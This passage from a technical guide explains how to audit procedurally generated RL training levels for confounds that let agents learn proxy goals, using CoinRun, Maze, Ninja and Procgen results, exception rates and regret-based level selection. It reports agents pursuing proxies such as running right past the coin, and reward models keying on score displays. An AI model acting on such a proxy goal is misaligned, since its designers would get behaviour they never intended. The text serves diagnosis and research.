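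In the default game, the coin is next to a wall at the end of the level, so three possible goals, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "keep moving right", all lead to the same place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), the later version of the paper by Koch and colleagues, describes a test that separated the last two by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The part that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had apparently learned different proxies from the same fixed arrangement.

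This is a problem for the time-step audit. In the constructed example, the agent moves right at every step, so "the agent moves right" is a constant feature and scores zero. Real agents also jump and sometimes wait, so the feature would vary a little, but it would still be true in most rows without a reward. The audit would flag the last column and the wall but probably miss the direction of travel, which best describes how Langosco and colleagues' agent behaved.

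### Measuring position from the right place

Whether a feature is constant can depend on how the auditor measures it. In CoinRun, the coin is always the same distance from the end wall, but its column varies because levels differ in length.

Suppose levels are 40, 60 or 80 columns long with equal probability, and the coin is always one column before the end. The coin's column is then 39, 59 or 79, which has an entropy of 1.585 bits. It also predicts the discounted return, because a more distant coin takes longer to reach. An auditor who recorded only the column would see that it varies and that its relationship to return has a harmless explanation, and would probably miss that the coin's distance from the wall at the end of the level is constant, with an entropy of zero.

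Auditors can find some of these relationships automatically by calculating the conditional entropy H(X|Y) for every pair of features. If it is zero, Y determines X. In this example, the level's length determines the coin's column. The same check would flag the relationship between road lanes and water lanes in Leaper's easy mode. The check doesn't use the reward, and it needs no significance test, since one counterexample is enough to rule a relationship out. It needs many rows for each value of Y, because a value that appears only once, like a seed, trivially determines every other feature. It also can't find relationships with quantities the auditor didn't record, such as the level's length.

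The agent's observations are a good guide to which measurements to use. CoinRun's images are centred on the character, so the agent can see that the coin is next to a wall but can't see the coin's column number.

Ratios can stay constant too. Langosco and colleagues built mazes containing keys and chests, in which the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and used up one key each time. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A table with separate columns for keys and chests could show both numbers varying without revealing that keys were always scarce.

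### Making a list of what stays fixed

Measures of dependence can't detect a constant feature, so an auditor needs to list separately what the generator holds fixed and which features it never separates. The auditor can look for these in three places.

Features that never vary are easiest to find in a sample of generated levels. The auditor records the features of each level in a table, calculates the entropy of every column, and lists the columns with zero entropy. This check covers only the features in the table, and a listed feature may still vary in rare levels that the sample missed.

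An auditor can read the generator's code to find out whether a feature is always fixed or was only fixed in the sample. The auditor would look for positions that the program sets from a constant or from the size of the level instead of choosing them at random. According to the *Procgen Benchmark* documentation, the code specific to each game is often less than 300 lines long, so reading it for all 16 games is feasible. The documentation also explains how to log a quantity from the game, using the number of keys held in Heist as its example, and an auditor could log the coin's position in the same way.

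The third place is the designers' own descriptions. Cobbe and colleagues give each Procgen game a short account of the rules, followed by a list of what the generator controls. They also state a general rule, which is that the generator usually places objects uniformly at random over the valid locations, subject to some constraints specific to each game. Those constraints are where to look for confounds. Four of the games show what this kind of reading can find:

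| Game | What varies | What stays fixed | Goals that no level separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Platform sections, crates, obstacles | The player starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right | Get the coin, or go to the right-hand end |
| Ninja | Platforms, bombs | The mushroom is at the end of the level | Get the mushroom, or go to the end |
| Climber | Platforms, monsters, most of the stars | The last platform has a star | Get the star on the last platform, or just reach that platform |
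| Maze | Size and layout of the maze, position of the cheese | There is one piece of cheese | None that depends on the cheese's position |

Ninja has the same flaw as CoinRun. An agent trained on it would probably run past a mushroom placed in the middle of a level. This prediction is based on a description of the game, and confirming it would require moving the mushroom and watching a trained agent.

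Climber is a milder case. The agent gets a small reward for each star and a larger one for collecting them all, so an agent that only climbs misses reward whenever it passes a star on the way up. The training levels therefore contain evidence that stars matter, but the last platform always has a star. To test whether the agent also values reaching the top, an auditor could build a level where the top platform is empty and the only star is lower down and off to one side.

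Descriptions of the generators aren't enough to identify which features are fixed. The lists of what each generator controls omit the cheese's position in Maze and the coin's position in CoinRun, yet the cheese is placed randomly and the coin is not. An auditor who assumed that everything unlisted was fixed would wrongly flag the cheese's position in Maze, and one who relied on the general rule about random placement would miss the problem in CoinRun. Sampling a handful of levels from each environment would probably settle the question.

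The audit should also check features other than position. In Jumper, the carrot may be above or below the rabbit, but an on-screen compass shows its direction and distance. If the compass is always right, as the description implies, no level can distinguish the goal of finding the carrot from the goal of following the compass. Langosco and colleagues tested a similar tie between colour and shape. They trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line was in the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted, so the list should include pairs like these even when neither feature looks suspicious.

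A list of features that never vary is valid only for particular generator settings. Procgen has options to make the backgrounds plain black, to use a single visual theme and to replace the artwork with single-colour rectangles. Each option fixes something that normally varies, and someone who uses it to simplify training may not think of this as changing the generator.

Some newer libraries make it easier to list the features that never vary. In *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), each environment comes with a list of properties that users can vary, including colours, textures, lighting, sizes, positions, friction and gravity. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls environments that give such direct control "controllable". An auditor can cross out the properties that varied during training to get a first draft of the list of fixed features.

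Once a feature is on the list, the designer can make it vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues spread CoinRun's coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, which was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere.

### Where the list ends

An obvious objection to this remedy is that the list of features that could have varied has no natural end. *Contextualize Me* (2022) introduces CARL, a library of environments with adjustable properties. In Fetch, where a simulated body has to reach a target, these properties include gravity, friction, joint stiffness, torso mass and the distance to the target. The designer chooses which properties to include, and the paper notes that limb length could be another. A designer could also add the number of limbs, the colour of the floor or the shape of the target. In CoinRun, the number of coins, gravity, the direction from start to finish and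 the absence of a second player are all constant.

Most features that never vary are harmless. Gravity is constant in CoinRun, for example, but it doesn't give the agent an alternative place to go. One way to shorten the list is to start from whatever triggers the reward and write down what always accompanies it: where it is, what is next to it, what it looks like, which way the agent travels to reach it, and what the screen shows when the agent gets the reward.

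Another way to find features that never vary is to compare generators. Cobbe and colleagues also made a variant of CoinRun called CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random across the platforms, so the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. Comparing the two games shows that CoinRun fixes the number of coins, their position and the direction of travel.

The third approach is to ask what will be different when the agent is in use. Auditors can remove a feature from the list if it will stay constant after training. This is probably the most useful of the three approaches, but it requires knowing the later conditions in advance, and designers often don't.

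The feature "this is a training level" is true of every training level by definition, so its entropy and its mutual information with the reward are both zero. A policy that gets the coin in every training level and stands still in all others earns the same return in training as a policy that always gets the coin. The designer can vary most constant features by adding levels in which they differ, but not this one, because any level added to the training set becomes a training level.

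In Procgen, the first seed and the number of levels fully determine the training set. With a first seed of 0 and 500 levels, the feature that never varies is "the seed is below 500". The agent never sees the seed, so it could act on this feature only by recognizing individual levels or noticing a visible difference between training and later use, such as a change in the artwork.

The entropy bound shows that training rewards can't rule out policies like this, not that agents will learn them. A policy with an extra condition that never applies in training earns no more reward there than the same policy without it, and may well be harder to learn. Langosco and colleagues argue that when training levels are varied and proxies are common, which goal an agent learns depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to favour some solutions over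 others that fit the data equally well. An audit of the levels can't measure those biases.

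## How many exceptions separate the goal from its proxy

If a designer moves some of CoinRun's coins, an agent that only runs right will sometimes miss the reward, so the training levels contain some evidence that the coin matters. Researchers have tested how much of this evidence agents need by varying the share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behavior. In some experiments a share of 1% or 2% made a large difference, while in others agents needed about 10%.

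### Distinguishing levels and the exception rate

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the levels that supply this evidence. Take an intended goal with reward function R, a proxy goal, and a policy π that pursues the proxy goal as well as possible. In a level θ, this policy may fall short of the best return under the intended goal by

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

This shortfall is the policy's regret. A level is distinguishing if at least one such policy has a regret above a chosen threshold C, and non-distinguishing if every such policy has zero regret. The exception rate α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and β is the share among levels the agent encounters after training. Goal misgeneralization is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

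A level that distinguishes the goal from one proxy may not distinguish it from another. A CoinRun level with the coin halfway along separates "get the coin" from "go to the right-hand end", but not from "touch anything round and yellow".

Moving the reward also doesn't always penalize an agent with the wrong goal. The default-trained agent in *CoinRun* missed only 41% of randomly placed coins, so if 2% of training levels had coins like these, such an agent would miss the coin by running right in at most about 0.8% of levels. In a maze, walls can make the cheese unreachable, as they did in about 7% of the levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated with randomly placed cheese. No policy can earn a reward in these levels, so they provide no evidence about the goal, and an auditor should count only the exceptions that an agent can solve.

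### Why training can tolerate a few exceptions

The first theorem in the same paper explains why a small number of exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that all returns lie between 0 and 1, and compare the best possible policy with one that pursues the proxy goal:

1. In the non-distinguishing levels, the two policies earn the same return.
2. In a distinguishing level, the best policy earns at most 1 and the proxy policy earns at least 0, so the proxy policy loses at most 1.
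3. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so on average the proxy policy loses at most α.

In symbols, with Λ for the mix of training levels,

$$V^R(\pi_{\text{proxy}};\Lambda)\ \ge\ V^R(\pi_{\text{best}};\Lambda)-\alpha$$

Real training doesn't find the best possible policy. If it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is at most ε, it can stop at the proxy policy. After training, that policy loses more than βC. For example, with an exception rate of 1%, the proxy policy's average return in training is within 0.01 of the best. If every later level is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the policy loses more than half of the maximum return.

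An average score can't reveal this kind of loss. A CoinRun player that heads for every coin but dies in 2% of levels has the same success rate as one that never dies but misses the coin in 2% of levels because it runs for the wall.

The theorem implies only that training could end with the proxy policy. An exception rate α above ε doesn't rule that policy out, because α is only an upper limit on the policy's loss. If pursuing the proxy leads to an average loss of c in each distinguishing level, the average loss over all levels is αc, and the policy stays within ε of the best until α exceeds ε/c. For example, if the wrong goal only sends the agent on a detour with a loss of 0.1, and ε is 0.01, training could still end with the proxy policy at an exception rate of up to 10%.

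### Experiments with moved coins and cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels, then tested them on levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted how often an agent missed the coin and went to the end of the level, and they counted deaths and getting stuck separately. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it and ran to the end much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Even the agents trained with every coin at the end did slightly better than this, so they may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

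The smallest nonzero share in this experiment was 2%, so the results don't show whether fewer exceptions would have been enough. If the agents trained on 100,000 levels, as in the group's other experiments, 2% is 2,000 levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues kept the coins near the end but moved them much more often. They placed each coin at a random multiple of 10% of the level's length, from some starting point up to 100%. "The rightmost 20%" means three positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%, so about two-thirds of the coins were away from the end. This was enough for agents to get coins anywhere in the level, based on results averaged over 10 training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. The agent trained on default levels earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so most of its successes were accidents.

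Local variation worked less well in Maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, varied the region's size from 1 to 16, and tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Larger regions gave better results, but the agents still tended to go to the corner until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

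The result makes more sense if the agents learned a different proxy. When the region is several squares wide, the cheese is usually not in the corner square itself, so most levels are exceptions to the proxy "go to the corner square". But none are exceptions to "go to the corner region, then to any cheese nearby".

A closer study of one of these agents fits this explanation. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent trained with cheese in a 5-by-5 region near the corner. The agent was tested in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split, so that it had to choose. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is also how often a prediction that it always reaches the cheese would be right. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the corner to the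 cheese, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese in steps. The straight-line distance still helped to predict the agent's choice after accounting for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese close by draws the agent to it. Training on cheese near the corner had taught the agent to go for cheese only in some circumstances.

The difference between the two games probably comes from their layout. A CoinRun agent passes most of the level on its way right, so a rule like "run right until a coin appears, then get it" works anywhere in the level, even if the agent learned it near the end. In a maze, the cheese may be down a branch that an agent on its way to the corner never enters.

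### Much smaller exception rates

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three simple maze games in which they could set the exception rate exactly. Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid with walls at random, and the agent is a mouse:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is normally in the top left corner. In the exceptions it can be anywhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese normally sits on a dish. In the exceptions they are apart, and touching the dish first ends the episode without a reward.
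- Keys and Chests is based on the key-and-chest mazes of Langosco and colleagues. Normal levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the exceptions have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

Agents were trained with exception rates from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%, and tested only on exceptions. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from the generator, agents needed an exception rate of about 10% to learn the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below these rates, they still did well on normal levels, but on exceptions they went to the corner, went to the dish or carried more keys than they could use. They failed because they had learned the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill.

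The exceptions were a small share of levels, but there were many of them. Agents in the two cheese games trained for 200 million steps, in batches of 256 new levels with 128 steps each, or about 1.6 million levels in total. At an exception rate of 1%, the agents in Cheese in the Corner met about 16,000 levels with the cheese in a random place and still learned to go to the corner. This is about eight times the 2,000 exceptions in a set of 100,000 CoinRun levels at a rate of 2%, although an agent that trains on a fixed set of levels sees each exception many times.

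### What a correlation of 0.99 hides

An audit that reports only a correlation can easily miss differences of this size. Suppose an auditor records 1,000 CoinRun episodes. The coin is in the last column in 980 of the levels and somewhere else in the other 20. For simplicity, suppose that the agent gets every coin, that each one takes it 100 steps, and that the episode ends there. With one row per time step, the counts are:

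| | Reward | No reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the last column | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Agent elsewhere | 20 | 99,000 | 99,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

For two yes-or-no variables, the correlation coefficient comes straight from these counts:

$$\rho=\frac{980\times 99{,}000-0\times 20}{\sqrt{980\times 99{,}020\times 1{,}000\times 99{,}000}}\approx 0.990$$

If all the coins had been in the last column, the correlation would have been 1. Moving 20 coins lowers it by only 0.01, although an increase from 0% to 2% was enough to change the behaviour of CoinRun agents substantially. Mutual information is slightly more sensitive, since the share of the reward's entropy that the last column explains falls from 100% to 97%. But an auditor who saw either number alone would probably conclude that position predicts the reward almost perfectly and that the generator has hardly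 improved.

In this example the correlation is close to √(1 − α). Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested exception rates from 0.001% to 10%. These rates would give correlations from about 0.999995 down to about 0.95, whether or not agents learned the intended goal.

The coefficient also can't show which goal the agent is pursuing. A second agent might ignore coins and run to the last column in every level, reaching it at step 100 and missing all 20 moved coins. If the recording stops at that step, the 20 rows in the "agent elsewhere, reward" cell move to the "last column, no reward" cell. The correlation is 0.990, the same as for the agent that gets every coin, because swapping the counts in these two cells doesn't change the formula's value.

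An audit should therefore report the number of exceptions next to any coefficient. The auditor can count them in the levels without running an agent. In this example, the coin is outside the last column in 20 of 1,000 levels. If the sample is random, the true rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. Rarer exceptions require larger samples. By the 3/n rule, the auditor needs about 300,000 levels for a 95% chance of finding at least one exception that occurs once in 100,000.

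### Why no exception rate is safe everywhere

An auditor can't compare the count with a fixed standard, such as 2%, because the thresholds in these experiments differ too much. Further tests by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the thresholds depend on things an audit of the levels can't measure.

Training length is one factor. In Cheese on a Dish with an exception rate of 0.1%, agents still went for the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with more training. This fits the theorem, because longer training brings the agent closer to the best policy and so reduces ε. Longer training helped less at lower exception rates, where even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not solve the problem.

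The number of exceptions needed also depends on how the agent sees the level. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object. The main experiments used one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish, which made the dish easier to learn about. With only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at low exception rates, and adding more copies made it much less robust. The levels and rewards were the same in every case, so an audit of the levels would have produced identical numbers for agents that learned different goals.

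The position of the exceptions matters too. In another version of Cheese in the Corner, the cheese in the exceptions was always within a square region around the corner. With ordinary training, agents did poorly when the cheese was outside the region, whatever the region's size. Training on the 5-by-5 region in Maze had a similar weakness, even though nearly all of its levels were exceptions in the narrow sense.

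An exception count is therefore more useful with two other pieces of information. The first is where the exceptions lie compared with where the reward might be after training. The second is how much reward an agent loses by pursuing the proxy. An auditor can measure this loss with a simple script that, for example, always runs right. If the loss is smaller than the shortfall that designers normally accept from a trained agent, the exceptions are probably too few or too mild to separate the goal from the proxy.

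In a game like CoinRun, where moving a coin is easy, it makes more sense to add plenty of exceptions than to look for the smallest number that works. The designer should still keep some normal levels, because agents trained only on exceptions in Keys and Chests did worse on levels with few keys and many chests, a kind they had never seen.

### Finding exceptions without naming the proxy

Adding exceptions requires knowing what to vary, and Shah and colleagues describe the difficulty of anticipating every relevant kind of variety as a core problem. Measuring regret can partly address this. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is out of its way, whatever it is pursuing instead. A program that searches for levels with high regret can therefore find distinguishing levels even if no one has specified the corner or the dish as something to vary.

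Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of several training methods that use this idea. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels, repeatedly samples new ones from the generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall, to produce new levels similar to those the agent finds hard.

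The paper's second theorem explains why this should work. A perfect policy has zero regret in every level. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its regret is at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average over any later mix of levels. The bound doesn't depend on the exception rate, because a single bad level is enough to raise the worst case. The guarantee covers only levels that the search can reach, and it assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant. If two levels look the same but require different actions, no policy can have zero regret in both.

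These methods chose distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would, except in one case in Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, at an exception rate of 1%, they all produced agents that went for the cheese, while ordinary training failed. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret values, which the researchers calculated by finding the shortest paths through each maze. It was robust in all three games at every positive rate they tested, down to one exception in 100,000 levels. The extra sampling roughly doubled the training time.

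These methods look for high regret instead of low scores, and the difference matters for unsolvable levels, which have low returns but zero regret because no policy could do better. When the researchers selected the levels with the lowest returns in Cheese in the Corner, mazes with no route to the cheese made up about 80% of the store for most exception rates, compared with about 18% of the normal levels.

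An auditor could also use regret without changing training, by running a trained agent on a large sample of levels and checking what the highest-regret levels have in common. In CoinRun's default levels this would find nothing, because an agent that runs right has no regret in any of them. The training methods have the same limitation. When the generator produced no exceptions, replay had none to keep. ACCEL worked without exceptions only when its edits could move the cheese, so it depended on someone having written an edit that varied the right feature.

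The other weak point is the estimate of regret. Outside simple mazes, the best possible return is usually unknown, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret "a fundamental challenge" for these methods. A common substitute is the agent's highest return so far in that level. If the agent has never reached the cheese there, both that figure and the estimated regret are zero, so the level looks as if the agent has nothing left to learn from it. The method therefore depends on the agent sometimes getting the reward by accident. This is unlikely in the exceptions in Keys and Chests, which have only three chests, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse there than ordinary training.

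*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports related problems in mazes where a locked door only occasionally blocks the way to the goal. The levels that require a key are rare but the hardest to learn, and methods that rely on random sampling failed in larger mazes. The paper proposes a different estimate of regret, based on drops in the agent's own prediction of its return. If the agent expected 0.8 partway through a level and ended with 0.2, it probably missed an opportunity. This estimate improved results for every method tested, but the paper studied difficulty, not wrong goals. Because the predictions can be too optimistic in impossible levels, the researchers also give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, which would include a level in which the agent always runs past the coin.

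## Episode length and other markers of progress

In almost any audit of recorded episodes, reward will be correlated with time. Long episodes may earn more or less than short ones, and an on-screen clock may predict when the reward arrives. Four causes can produce similar correlation coefficients but call for different responses: discounting makes late rewards worth less, success or death often ends the episode, timers advance while the agent makes progress, and some games display the score.

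### Why longer levels are worth less

In Ninja, the agent gets 10 points for reaching the mushroom and nothing for anything else. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two levels that start with the agent, the bombs and the platform in equivalent positions. A standard agent finished one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With their discount factor of 0.999, the two successes are worth

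$$10\times 0.999^{24}\approx 9.76\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10\times 0.999^{50}\approx 9.51$$

The short level has a black background and the long one a blue background. An agent trained on these levels can learn that black means slightly more reward, although the colour has no effect on anything.

How serious this looks depends on the statistic. If half of all levels were like the first and half like the second, colour would share 1 bit with the discounted return, the maximum possible. But the discounted returns differ by only about 2.6%. Without discounting, both returns are exactly 10, so the mutual information is zero. It makes sense to calculate the mutual information with and without discounting, and to report the difference in return in points alongside the bits.

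This can happen even if the generator doesn't link colour and length. Suppose it picks one of ten backgrounds at random, and level lengths have a standard deviation of 15 steps. In 200 levels, each background appears about 20 times, so its average length will typically differ from the true mean by 15/√20, or 3.4 steps, by chance. With 10,000 levels, the difference falls to about 0.5 steps. An audit of a large sample would correctly find that colour and length are independent, and a permutation test on the 200 levels would usually find nothing unusual. But an agent that repeatedly plays the same 200 levels can still learn the accidental pattern.

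### Why the value estimate needs the length

Raileanu and Fergus used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of the current situation (the discounted reward still to come). It makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic predicted.

With n steps left in a Ninja level, the correct value is 10 × 0.999ⁿ, so the critic's prediction has to depend on n. The agent's observation covers only part of the level and often doesn't show how far away the end is. The critic can still predict well on the training levels by recognizing each one, for instance from its background, and memorizing its length. The actor doesn't need the length, because the right move is to go right whether the level is short or long.

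The actor and critic usually share most of one network, which training adjusts to increase a single combined objective:

$$J=J_{\text{policy}}-\alpha_1 L_{\text{value}}+\alpha_2 S$$

The first term rewards good actions, the second penalizes the critic's squared error, and S is a bonus for trying varied actions. Training to reduce the critic's error can lead the shared network to represent the background. The actor uses the same features, so an unfamiliar background can change its actions.

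Raileanu and Fergus found some evidence that agents memorize episode lengths. In one Ninja level, the value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly from start to finish, as the true values do, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. In Plunder and Maze, agents trained on more levels had larger value errors and did better on new levels. This second finding is weaker evidence, because more levels probably cause both results by being harder to memorize and by teaching the agent to play better.

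### What separate networks changed

The researchers' first method, DAAC, gives the critic its own network and trains the actor's network to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage is the extra return from taking a particular action rather than following the current policy. In the two Ninja levels, wasting one step loses about 0.0098 points in the short level and 0.0095 in the long one. The levels' values differ by 0.25 points, about 26 times the loss from a wasted step, so recognizing the level improves value predictions much more than advantage predictions.

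A second method, IDAAC, also tries to remove information about time from the actor's features. Another network predicts which of two observations from the same episode came first, based on their features, and training pushes the actor's network towards features that make this prediction no better than chance.

Both methods set records on Procgen in 2021. The scores below are averaged over all 16 games and are relative to ordinary PPO after training on 200 levels. Phasic policy gradient is an earlier method that also separates the two networks.

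| | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Phasic policy gradient | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Hiding the order of observations added only 1.4 points to the score on new levels, while the standard deviation between runs was about 6. In Ninja, the game that motivated the work, IDAAC scored higher than PPO on both training levels (8.9 against 7.3) and new levels (6.8 against 5.9). The gap between training and new levels did not shrink, so IDAAC's higher scores did not come from less overfitting.

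Neither method addresses the fixed position of Ninja's mushroom, because an agent that simply heads for the right-hand end also does well on the new levels.

### Later explanations

Garcin and colleagues confirmed that separate networks help on Procgen, even against a shared network with four times as many parameters. But training the actor's network to predict advantages made no noticeable difference to performance. They also proved a limit on how much worse an agent can do on new levels than on its training levels:

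$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z;L)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels, I(Z;L) is the information (in nats) that the actor's features Z carry about which level the agent is in, and D is twice the largest possible value. With 200 levels and values up to 10, features that identify every level perfectly carry 5.3 nats, so the gap could be as large as 4.6 points. If the features carried no information about the level, there would be no gap. The limit applies only to new levels from the same generator.

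Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, instead gave the critic more information about the level by including its index number, which they hid from the actor. Across the 16 Procgen games, two versions of this method raised the average score on 600 new levels by 21.2% and 40.8%. In Ninja, the better version raised the average score from 3.39 to 4.39.

They explain this by errors in the training signal. Suppose a critic can't distinguish the two Ninja levels and predicts the average, 9.64, for both. An agent that wastes 12 steps in the short level still earns 9.65, so training reinforces its mistakes. A perfect run in the long level earns 9.51, so training discourages it. These errors balance out in the average update, but each update also changes which actions the agent tries next, so the errors can still slow learning.

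A test on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, supports this. Giving the critic the level's index produced better agents when the two levels had different gravity, but made no systematic difference when the gravity was the same. Training and testing used the same two levels, so overfitting can't explain the gain. On Procgen both explanations could be right, because giving the critic the index also makes it less necessary to identify the level from the image. The Procgen baseline was also weak. It scored 3.39 in Ninja, compared with 5.9 for Raileanu and Fergus's PPO agent, so the percentage gains may not carry over to stronger agents.

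### When success or failure ends the episode

Episode length can affect the return, but the outcome can also determine the length. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) uses BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in which an episode ends when the agent solves the task or runs out of steps, so finishing early means success. An early finish means failure in CartPole, where the episode ends when the pole falls, and can mean either success or failure in CoinRun.

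Mixing failed and successful episodes can reverse the sign of the correlation between episode length and return. Suppose that out of 1,000 CoinRun episodes, 100 end in death at step 20, 450 reach the coin at step 50 and 450 reach it at step 150. With a discount factor of 0.999, the successes have returns of 9.51 and 8.61. The correlation is −1 among the successes, but the early deaths make it +0.31 across all episodes.

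*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that isolates this effect. In both tasks, the agent can either keep moving between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in the first task and −1 in the second, so the best policy is to continue as long as possible in the first and end the episode immediately in the second. An algorithm biased toward ending episodes early will do well on the second task and badly on the first, regardless of what it has learned.

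Some imitation-learning algorithms, which infer a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of receiving one, are biased towards longer or shorter episodes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested a popular one, GAIL, with different forms of the inferred reward. When the reward was always positive, agents failed to learn the tasks and prolonged every episode to the time limit. When it was always negative, they did better if finishing the task was the only way to end an episode, but they often ended it in other ways if they could.

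According to the documentation of imitation, a library of imitation and reward learning algorithms, an algorithm needs to learn only the sign of the reward in CartPole and in MountainCar, where the episode ends when a car reaches a hilltop. By default, several of the library's algorithms cannot be trained on episodes of variable length. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed such episodes for the same reason. In its robot tasks, falling over incurred a penalty instead of ending the episode, and in its Atari games the agent received no signal when an episode ended.

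### Timers and time limits

A timer on the screen can predict progress without affecting it. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agent highlighted the timer. They then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, including the timer, and it still reached their training target of 5,000 points. Because the game is deterministic, a clock is probably enough for an agent to replay memorized moves.

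When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are modest but unlikely to be noise, since the standard deviation between runs was 40. Other cues remained, such as clouds and textures that move backward as the character moves forward, and the maps highlighted those too. The researchers also covered the whole scoreboard at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the timer.

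Some tasks require a clock, so hiding every clock would be a mistake. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which the agent can wait in a safe state for no reward or jump once for 1 point. After the jump, it loses 1 point on every further step. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, which requires knowing the time. If the episode has more than one step, an agent without a clock can do no better than never jumping.

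The time remaining also affects value when every episode has the same length. In a task that pays 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.99, the reward still to come is worth almost 100 points when 1,000 steps remain and 9.6 points when ten remain, even if the scene looks identical. In a pole-balancing task, Pardo and colleagues found that an agent given the remaining time learned that value declines over the episode, while an agent without it learned a constant average.

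The clock is a confound only if the time limit will not apply after training. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. With the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward as the episode ended, gaining a little distance before falling. This policy suits a race of fixed length but not a robot that has to keep going. To train a robot to keep going, Pardo and colleagues stopped treating the time limit as the end of all future reward. The robot then learned to hop for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200.

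### Displays that show the reward

A score counter is a more direct problem because it records the reward itself. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models, networks that predict the reward from the screen. Designers use them when they can't write down a reward function. To find out what the models relied on, the researchers blurred one part of the image at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed.

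In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the ball's position mattered most to the model's predictions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display mattered most, because the game updates it in the same step as the reward and the model only has to detect that some pixels have changed. Breakout updates the score one step later, which is too late to help. Removing the score left the Breakout model's predictions unchanged but made the Seaquest model's much noisier.

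It is less clear how much this matters for an agent. Agents trained with the Seaquest reward model earned 712 points with the score visible and 540 without it. But the scores of agents trained on the true reward dropped even more, from 1,746 to 934, so the reward model may not have caused the decline.

On-screen markers of progress are easy to hide. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* blacked out the score in all seven of its Atari games, along with a count of enemy ships in one and a speedometer in another. The test environment library seals includes a tool that paints over chosen rectangles of the screen. Most of the Atari games in seals still show the score, according to its *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, so users have to apply the tool themselves.

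### Checks that separate them

An auditor can distinguish the four cases by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible source | Check | Result if this is the source |
|---|---|---|
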